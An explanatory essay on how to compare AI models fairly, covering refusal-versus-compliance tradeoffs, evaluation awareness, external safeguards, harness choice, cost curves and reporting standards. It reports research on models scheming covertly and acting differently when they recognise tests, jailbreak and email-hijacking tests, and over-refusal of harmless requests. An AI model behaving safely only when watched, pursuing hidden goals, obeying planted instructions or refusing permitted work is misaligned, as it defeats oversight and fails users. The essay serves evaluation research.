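Model A looks safer than model B if a table shows only how often each answers harmful requests. Suppose 1% of real requests are harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, A answers 2 harmful ones and refuses 3,960 harmless ones, while B answers 5 harmful ones and refuses 99 harmless ones. Choosing A prevents 3 harmful answers but adds 3,861 needless refusals. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers concern biological weapons, but hardly if they concern rude jokes.

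Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 open-weight models. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes many harmless requests that sound unsafe:

| Model | Harmful requests with an unsafe answer | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata 7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
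| DeepSeek R1 7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Qwen and Llama look about equally safe on harmful requests, but Llama refuses 14 times as many harmless ones. Airavata does badly on both. Across all 21 models, the rates of harmful answers and of refusals of harmless requests had a correlation of −0.03, although with so few models the true correlation could be from about −0.46 to 0.41. Two AI judges largely agreed about refusals of harmless requests but often disagreed about harmful answers, so the harmful-answer rates in the first column are less certain.

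Making a model refuse more harmful requests can also make it answer fewer harmless ones, even if the two kinds of refusal are only weakly correlated across models. *OPIUM* (2026) describes an experiment that strengthened refusal in a Qwen model by changing its internal activity. The attack success rate fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered in full also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. The correlation across models can be weak despite this trade-off because models can differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

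The refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests the tester uses. Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of those in OR-Bench but 2.8% of those in BOLD, which are based on Wikipedia. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open-weight model Beam refused 2.3% of 100,000 prompts from real conversations, compared with 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Beam was less likely to answer harmless requests on safety-related topics, so its low refusal rate in ordinary conversations is a poor guide to how often it would refuse a security researcher's harmless requests.

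Even the scoring rule can favour a model that treats everything as dangerous. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this useless strategy scores 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

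### Failure that looks like refusal

A model can also get a good safety score by attempting a harmful task and failing. AgentHarm gives models harmful tasks that take several steps. Wang and colleagues calculate the safety score as one minus the average share of each task's requirements that the model meets, so a failed attempt counts the same as a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score of 18 models, 0.89, although it was among the weakest on science questions. But Mistral Nemo did even worse on science questions and scored only 0.35, so weak models don't always get high safety scores.

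Harmless tasks of similar difficulty can help separate inability from refusal. Suppose model A completes 10% of harmful tasks and 30% of similar harmless ones, while model B completes 20% and 90%. If neither refuses the harmless tasks, A seems to attempt about a third of the harmful tasks (10/30) and B about 22% (20/90). A is less likely to refuse harmful tasks but also less capable of completing them. B could do more damage today, but A might become more dangerous than B with better tools.

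### Recognising a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so its score may not predict its behaviour in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes joint work with OpenAI on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. OpenAI reports that anti-scheming training reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

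Both organisations warn that evaluation awareness complicates these results. After the training, o3's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 4.5% of cases, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini's did so in 5.5%, up from 0.9%. In a separate experimental run at OpenAI that aimed at capability and included no safety training, the share rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found that adding or removing remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" in the models' reasoning changed how often the models took covert actions.

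Remarks about tests rose by 2.2 percentage points while o3's covert actions fell by 12.6, so the increase in remarks is too small to explain the whole improvement. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the effect of recognising tests could be larger than the increase in remarks.

Models also differ in how well they recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best.

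Small differences in these results are unreliable. Using questions chosen for one model lowered another model's result by up to 0.08, and the ranking could change depending on which model produced the real transcripts. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or change their behaviour.

The effect on a comparison depends on both recognition and behaviour. Suppose a model behaves unsafely in a share u of real cases. It recognises a share r of the test cases as tests, and in those its unsafe rate is lower by d. The test then measures:

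observed unsafe rate = u − r × d

Suppose models A and B both behave unsafely in 20% of real cases and 20% of the tests they don't recognise as tests, but in only 5% of the tests they do recognise. If A recognises 80% of the tests and B recognises 20%, their observed unsafe rates are 8% and 17%, so A looks about twice as safe. But a model may also take more risks when it thinks nothing real is at stake. If both models behave unsafely in 30% of the tests they recognise, the observed rates are 28% and 22%, and A looks less safe. A reader cannot tell which model the test favours without knowing how each model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test.

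The way a prompt describes the situation can raise or lower a model's safety score. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different descriptions of the situation. Saying that a grader would assess the response lowered the average share of requests answered from 18.0% to 13.2%, and saying that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Some models may therefore become cautious whenever a prompt stresses that their answer matters. Calling the situation hypothetical raised the share by 30 percentage points for one Qwen model. Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks overstate safety, but the Qwen result suggests that a test that seems unreal can also understate it.

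Outsiders often cannot measure how suspecting a test affects the behaviour of the models they want to compare. *SayDo* (2026) tests models in conversation and in control of simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of cases where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of other cases. Part of that difference may arise because more obviously dangerous tasks also look more like tests. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries showed no sign of suspicion, and the GPT models' reasoning was visible too rarely for a firm conclusion. These results do not show that DeepSeek's model recognises tests more often than the others do.

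### Filters around the model

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the system-level safeguards that a company may add to its own service. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI left these safeguards on for US models in the safety tests and turned them off only for the capability tests. It ran GLM-5.2 and other Chinese models on its own servers without such safeguards. All the models kept their built-in refusal training.

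Each setting answers a different question:

| Setting | Question it answers | Did CAISI use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, safeguards off | How much can the model do if nothing outside it blocks the task? | Yes, for capability |
| Closed model, safeguards on | What will the public service do for a user? | Yes, for safety |
| Open model on the tester's own servers | What will the model do for someone who downloads it? | Yes, for both |
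| Open model through its developer's service | What will that service do for a customer? | No |
| Open model with its refusal training removed | What could an attacker who alters the model get from it? | No |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusal training. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved developing working attacks without an openly malicious purpose.

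CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in emails, calendar events or documents that an AI agent reads. None of the public attacks it selected succeeded against GLM-5.2. When attacks were adapted to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open models did, but not for as long as the closed US models.

These results compare what people can obtain, so they help in judging which release makes misuse easier, but they do not show which developer trained its model better to refuse. Suppose a US service answers 10% of sensitive questions with its safeguards on and would answer 35% with them off, while an open model answers 50%. Of the 40-point gap, 15 points come from the models and 25 from the safeguards. CAISI's published results include only the equivalents of the 10% and 50% figures.

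The same problem arises when a reader combines a model's capability and safety results. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench with its safeguards off, but CAISI measured its refusals with the safeguards on, so the two results do not describe the same product.

CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, found much larger gaps. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models. Agents based on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow hijackers' instructions as those based on leading US models. CAISI's announcement does not state which system-level safeguards were active, so readers cannot tell from it how much of either gap comes from the models themselves.

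### Missing safety results

Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but, according to CAISI, no results of its own on safeguards, hijacking or cyber capability. Readers who relied on the developer's figures therefore couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 helps with attacks more readily than other models do.

Other developers often leave similar gaps. Baack and colleagues found no safety benchmarks in launch announcements, and Kaur found that developers' safety documents rarely give full counts. Neither study shows how often two developers publish results from the same safety test under the same conditions. The developer in the Beam report did better by testing its own model and two rivals on the same prompts with the same judge and publishing all three refusal rates.

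Independent testers can fill some of these gaps, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2. This is easiest for open models. Testing a closed model without its system-level safeguards requires the developer's cooperation, so most outsiders can test only the public service.

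## How should a comparison of models be designed and reported?

Someone who can run both models can prevent many of the distortions that a reader of published tables can only suspect, and much of this work comes before the first run. Suppose a company wants to choose between models A and B for repairing its software. "A is better at coding" is too vague to test. The company could instead test the claim that A repairs more faults in Python projects than B when both run in harness H, with one attempt per task and a limit of $2 per attempt. This claim fixes the estimand because it specifies the tasks, the conditions and the scoring. It also settles which results would count against it, so a win for B in a different harness would not refute it.

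Next, the tester chooses the tests, the comparators and the rules for excluding results, and writes them down before seeing any scores. NAAIMES, the international measurement network, calls this preregistration in its guide for outside testers. Under its definition, testers review and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model. A dated public copy of the plan lets outsiders check whether the tester kept to it.

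Exclusion rules can decide a close comparison. Suppose model A solves 340 of 500 tasks and runs out of time on 20, while model B solves 345 and runs out of time on 5. If timeouts count as failures, B leads by 69.0% to 68.0%. If the tester drops each model's timeouts, A leads by 70.8% to 69.7%. Both rules are defensible, so a tester who picks one after seeing the results can determine which model comes out ahead.

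Testers who adapt prompts or settings to a model need separate items for this tuning. NAAIMES calls tuning on the items used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. On a small benchmark, this split makes the final comparison much less precise. A quarter of GPQA-Diamond is about 50 questions, and testing on those instead of all 198 would double the standard error of a lead. NAAIMES adds that the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a tester could also tune on similar questions from elsewhere and keep the whole benchmark for the final test.

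Before the main run, the tester should try to reproduce a published score, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This can expose faults that are otherwise hard to see. Epoch AI found that one host of gpt-oss never received the correct reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The acceptable gap between the two scores depends on how much results vary between runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of four has a standard error of 1 point. An average 3 points below a well-measured published score then suggests a fault, while one 1 point below does not. The check covers only the software it uses, so a tester who plans to run agents should also reproduce an agent's score.

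Then both models attempt the same items under conditions the tester has declared. Reading a sample of the logs before analysing the scores is worth the time. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had already paid for their runs of a customer service benchmark when a search of the logs showed that one harness contained examples from the benchmark itself. They discarded those results. On another benchmark, they found eight cases in which an agent had come across the official answers online.

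The tester should compare the models item by item, with a paired standard error, and then repeat the comparison under other defensible choices. They should also publish the result for every item, including failed runs, and the settings they tried and dropped. Publishing everything can leak a benchmark's questions into future training data. Epoch AI puts its logs behind a test that blocks automated visitors, and for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath it shows logs for only ten public questions. Even when a benchmark is secret, a tester can publish whether each model got each numbered item right, which is enough for a paired comparison and reveals no questions.

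### One harness for every model, or the best for each?

The main disagreement about design concerns the harness. Stanford's HELM project made an early and influential argument for treating every model alike. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 kinds of task, including 16 core ones. Before then, the average model had published results on only 17.9% of the core tasks. The original papers on Google's T5 and one of Anthropic's models had no test in common. HELM raised the average coverage to 96.0%. Its tests cost $38,001 for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones.

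Liang and colleagues gave all the models the same prompts because they wanted to compare models, and prompting also affects scores. They kept the prompts plain to encourage developers to build models that respond to ordinary instructions. They conceded that these prompts may suit some models better than others. Changing the details of a prompt could raise one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%, so identical prompts could put a model at a serious disadvantage.

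CAISI runs every model in the same simple agent harness. It notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. A common harness distorts a comparison only if it lowers some models' scores more than others'.

The alternative is to run each model in the best harness available for it. This measures the performance a customer can get, but the result depends on how much work each developer put into its harness. A company with fifty engineers on its coding tool may beat a rival with a better model and no tool. Epoch AI also warns that customising the harness for each model risks fitting the harness to the test. It recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to measure the most that current systems can do.

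Much of this disagreement disappears once testers specify whether they are comparing models or finished products. But running every model in the same harness does not fully isolate the model, as the argument over ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses showed. Testers who want to compare the models themselves need to run them in at least two harnesses.

### Crossing models with harnesses

In a crossed design, every model runs in every harness. Here is an invented example, with scores in percent:

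| | Plain shared harness | A's own harness | B's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 72 | 61 |
| Model B | 63 | 64 | 68 |

B leads by 3 points in the plain harness, which is the best evidence here about the models by themselves. A leads by 4 points when each model uses its own harness, which is what matters to someone buying a finished product. The crossed design also shows where A's 4 points come from:

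product lead = lead in the plain harness + A's gain from its own harness − B's gain from its own harness

4 = −3 + 12 − 5

A's developer has built the more helpful harness, but only for its own model. B gains just 1 point from it. Averaged over the three harnesses, B leads by 0.7 points. That average would be useful to someone who builds software for many harnesses, if these three are typical.

Kapoor and colleagues compared nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, using a partly crossed design. The comparison took 21,730 task attempts and cost about $40,000. Previously, testers had run four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so a tester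 who used only one of these harnesses would have favoured one company's models.

They also built a general-purpose harness and compared it with specialised ones on two benchmarks, using 12 combinations of model and effort setting on each. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 cases on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on the other, so using one harness for many kinds of task tends to understate what models can do. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 cases.

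The best harness can differ between versions of the same model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared results on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Replacing a specialised harness with Claude Code cut the cost for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's.

Every added harness requires another full set of runs. A tester who can add only one should probably choose the one most likely to help the lower-scoring model. If A leads in the shared harness and still leads in B's own harness, the claim that A is better becomes much stronger.

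### Equal budgets and score-cost curves

Two models in the same harness may still use very different amounts of computation. Testers can cap the tokens, as CAISI did with one million weighted tokens for PortBench and its hacking test and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. This shows what each model achieves with the same amount of reading and writing. Testers can instead cap spending to show what a customer gets for a given price, but those results go out of date when prices change, as when the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. If testers publish token counts as well as costs, readers can recalculate the results with new prices.

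Any single budget can favour one model, so a fuller comparison plots score against cost at several budgets. The Pareto frontier is the upper edge of this chart, made up of the best scores available at each cost. Kapoor and colleagues draw straight lines between agents on the frontier, because a user can divide tasks between two of them. If one agent solves 20% of tasks for $10 and another solves 40% for $50, sending half the tasks to each solves 30% for $30 on average. An agent that solves 28% for $30 is therefore below the frontier.

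On average, fewer than a third of the models that Kapoor and colleagues tested on a benchmark were on its cost-score frontier. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven, more than any other model. That doesn't make Gemini 2.0 Flash the best model, because the frontier starts at zero cost and zero score. The agent with the most successes per dollar is therefore always on it, even if it solves few tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.40 per million output tokens, compared with $75 for Claude Opus 4.1. When Kapoor and colleagues measured tokens instead of dollars, Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks, up from one.

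A score-cost curve is most useful to a buyer with a known budget, who can read off the best choice for that budget. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Testing several reasoning efforts is also worthwhile, because the most expensive setting may not be a model's best. In 21 of 36 comparisons between a higher and a lower effort, the higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy, though chance probably explains some of these results.

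### What reporting standards ask for

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, the voluntary US guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, and took comments until the end of March. The draft groups its recommended practices into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked commenters which practices were established and which were only emerging, so it evidently did not consider all of them settled.

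The NAAIMES guide, published in July 2026, builds on this draft and is more specific about records. It tells testers to keep every input and output, the judge's logs, the model version, the host, the exact version of the code and all settings, and to report uncertainty with every result. The guide does not cover safeguard tests or how to interpret results, and it leaves most of the special problems of agents to other documents. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring evaluations to show that their results are valid and reproducible. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, gives more general principles.

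Every Eval Ever is a common file format for test results and a public collection that held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. A record can include who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and how they calculated the score. A second file can hold the result for each item. Few of these fields are required, because Batzner and colleagues wanted to include older results with incomplete records. Unknown settings are shown as missing rather than filled in with defaults.

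The collection includes MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, Meta's LLaMA 65B, from testers who used different harnesses. Another model scoring 55 would look better or worse than LLaMA depending on which figure a table used. Readers can spot this problem if the table lists the harness used for each score.

Most published results lack such information. The service that ran the model is unknown or missing in 98% of the collection's rows. This figure falls to 73% when each of the 31 source formats gets equal weight, because the largest sources lack this information most often. With the same weighting, the temperature is missing from 77% of rows. Contributors took many of these results from existing papers and leaderboards, so the rates describe the reporting habits that the format is meant to change and do not measure whether it has changed them.

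Batzner and colleagues tested whether detailed records help to find errors. They reran three models on 14 of HELM's tests and compared their results with the official ones item by item. They found two faults that an average score would have hidden. On one reasoning test, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the new answers were not blank and scored slightly higher. On another test, the two runs had used entirely different examples, although both followed the same procedure.

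This is good evidence that item-level records help in checking a result, but not that comparisons become more accurate when testers follow a standard. To test that directly, researchers could give several teams the same two models, have half the teams follow the guidance, and see which half came closer to the result of a much larger evaluation. Work on such questions seems to be at an early stage; a report published by NIST sketches a possible way to evaluate whether AI standards achieve their goals.

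There is little evidence on adoption either. Batzner and colleagues count over a hundred data contributions but acknowledge that the format's value depends on whether developers and leaderboards use it. Türkoğlu scored 40 reports on open-weight models against five items of good reporting, and 24 met none. Those items differ from the ones in the government guides, but the result suggests that many reports do not yet follow voluntary advice.

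### When A leads in 15 of 24 combinations

Even a well-planned comparison involves choices that could reasonably have been different. A sensitivity analysis repeats the comparison with the alternatives. Suppose the company's tester has four defensible sets of tests, two harnesses and three ways of weighting the tests, which makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. A leads in 15 of them:

| Test set | Weightings with A ahead, harness H | Weightings with A ahead, harness J |
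|---|---|---|
| All tests | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Without tests that are too easy | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Held-out tests only | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Long tasks only | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

A leads in all 12 combinations that use harness H and in 3 of the 12 that use harness J. The tester can therefore claim that A scored higher in harness H for every test set and weighting tried, and that B usually scored higher in harness J. The results don't show that A is better in general. If the company has already decided to use harness J, the results for harness H are irrelevant to its decision.

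The share of combinations in which A leads, 15 of 24 or 62.5%, depends on which combinations the tester chose, so it is not the probability that A is the better model. With the same models, adding a third harness that closely resembles H, with A ahead in all 12 new combinations, would raise the share to 27 of 36, or 75%. Adding a near-copy of J instead would lower it to 18 of 36, or 50%.

The combinations also aren't separate pieces of evidence, because the three weightings reuse the same scores and the test sets overlap. One lucky run can therefore produce several wins. Counting wins also treats a lead of 0.2 points the same as a lead of 6. Reporting the size of each lead with its margin of error removes this last problem.

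To get a probability, the reader would have to estimate how likely each choice is to be the relevant one. A company that thinks it has an 80% chance of using harness H, and considers the test sets and weightings equally relevant, could calculate 0.8 × 12/12 + 0.2 × 3/12 = 85%. This is only the chance that the relevant combination is one in which A scored higher. It depends on the company's plans and doesn't account for random variation in the scores.

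Testers cannot vary everything, so they should concentrate on choices that affect the two models differently. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) draw this distinction in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, a study of how closely speech models represent the acoustic differences between vowels. Changing which vowels they compared, while keeping the number fixed, changed the gap between two kinds of representation by 0.146 on average, although the gap itself was only 0.0545. Increasing the number of vowels from 5 to 28 changed it by just 0.005. The rankings of models were stable across the choices they examined, but the rankings of languages were not. Although the study doesn't use a standard benchmark, a benchmark tester could similarly use a small pilot to find out which choices change the gap before running the full analysis.

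They also cite a brain imaging study in which seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same data. Each team analysed the data differently, and their reported results differed. Someone who saw only one team's result, however carefully obtained, could not have known that other analyses led to different results.

### When only published scores exist

Most readers can't run either model. They can still ask a few questions about any two scores:

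- Do both come from the same version of the benchmark, with the same items and the same scoring?
- Did one tester produce both, and if not, who produced each?
- Were the harness, tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts the same?
- Does each score belong to a version of the model that people can use?
- Which tests did the source leave out, especially ones it reported for an earlier model?
- Is the lead too large to be chance?

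A rough upper limit on the margin of error for one model's lead over another is 139 points divided by the square root of the number of items. This assumes that each model attempts each item once and that there are no groups of related items. The limit is about 14 points for 100 items, 6 for 500 and 4.4 for 1,000. A lead above the limit is unlikely to be due to chance, but a smaller one may still be real because comparing the models item by item usually gives a narrower margin.

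If the notes don't give the testing conditions, the best remedy is to find results from someone who has run both models the same way. If nobody has, a small lead doesn't show which model is better.

Even a skilled tester can't always fill the gap. Epoch AI has no results of its own for models that their developers used only internally, such as Google's PaLM. Even when a closed model is available, the tester can't be sure of getting the same model twice. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name or telling anyone. Testing can also cost too much. In their project, the average cost of testing a model ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to over $450 on the most expensive, and they left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the most expensive one because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

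Once a developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer run it in a new harness or on new questions. If someone saved its answers, a later tester can rescore them with a corrected rule, but can't find out how the model would have responded to a different prompt.
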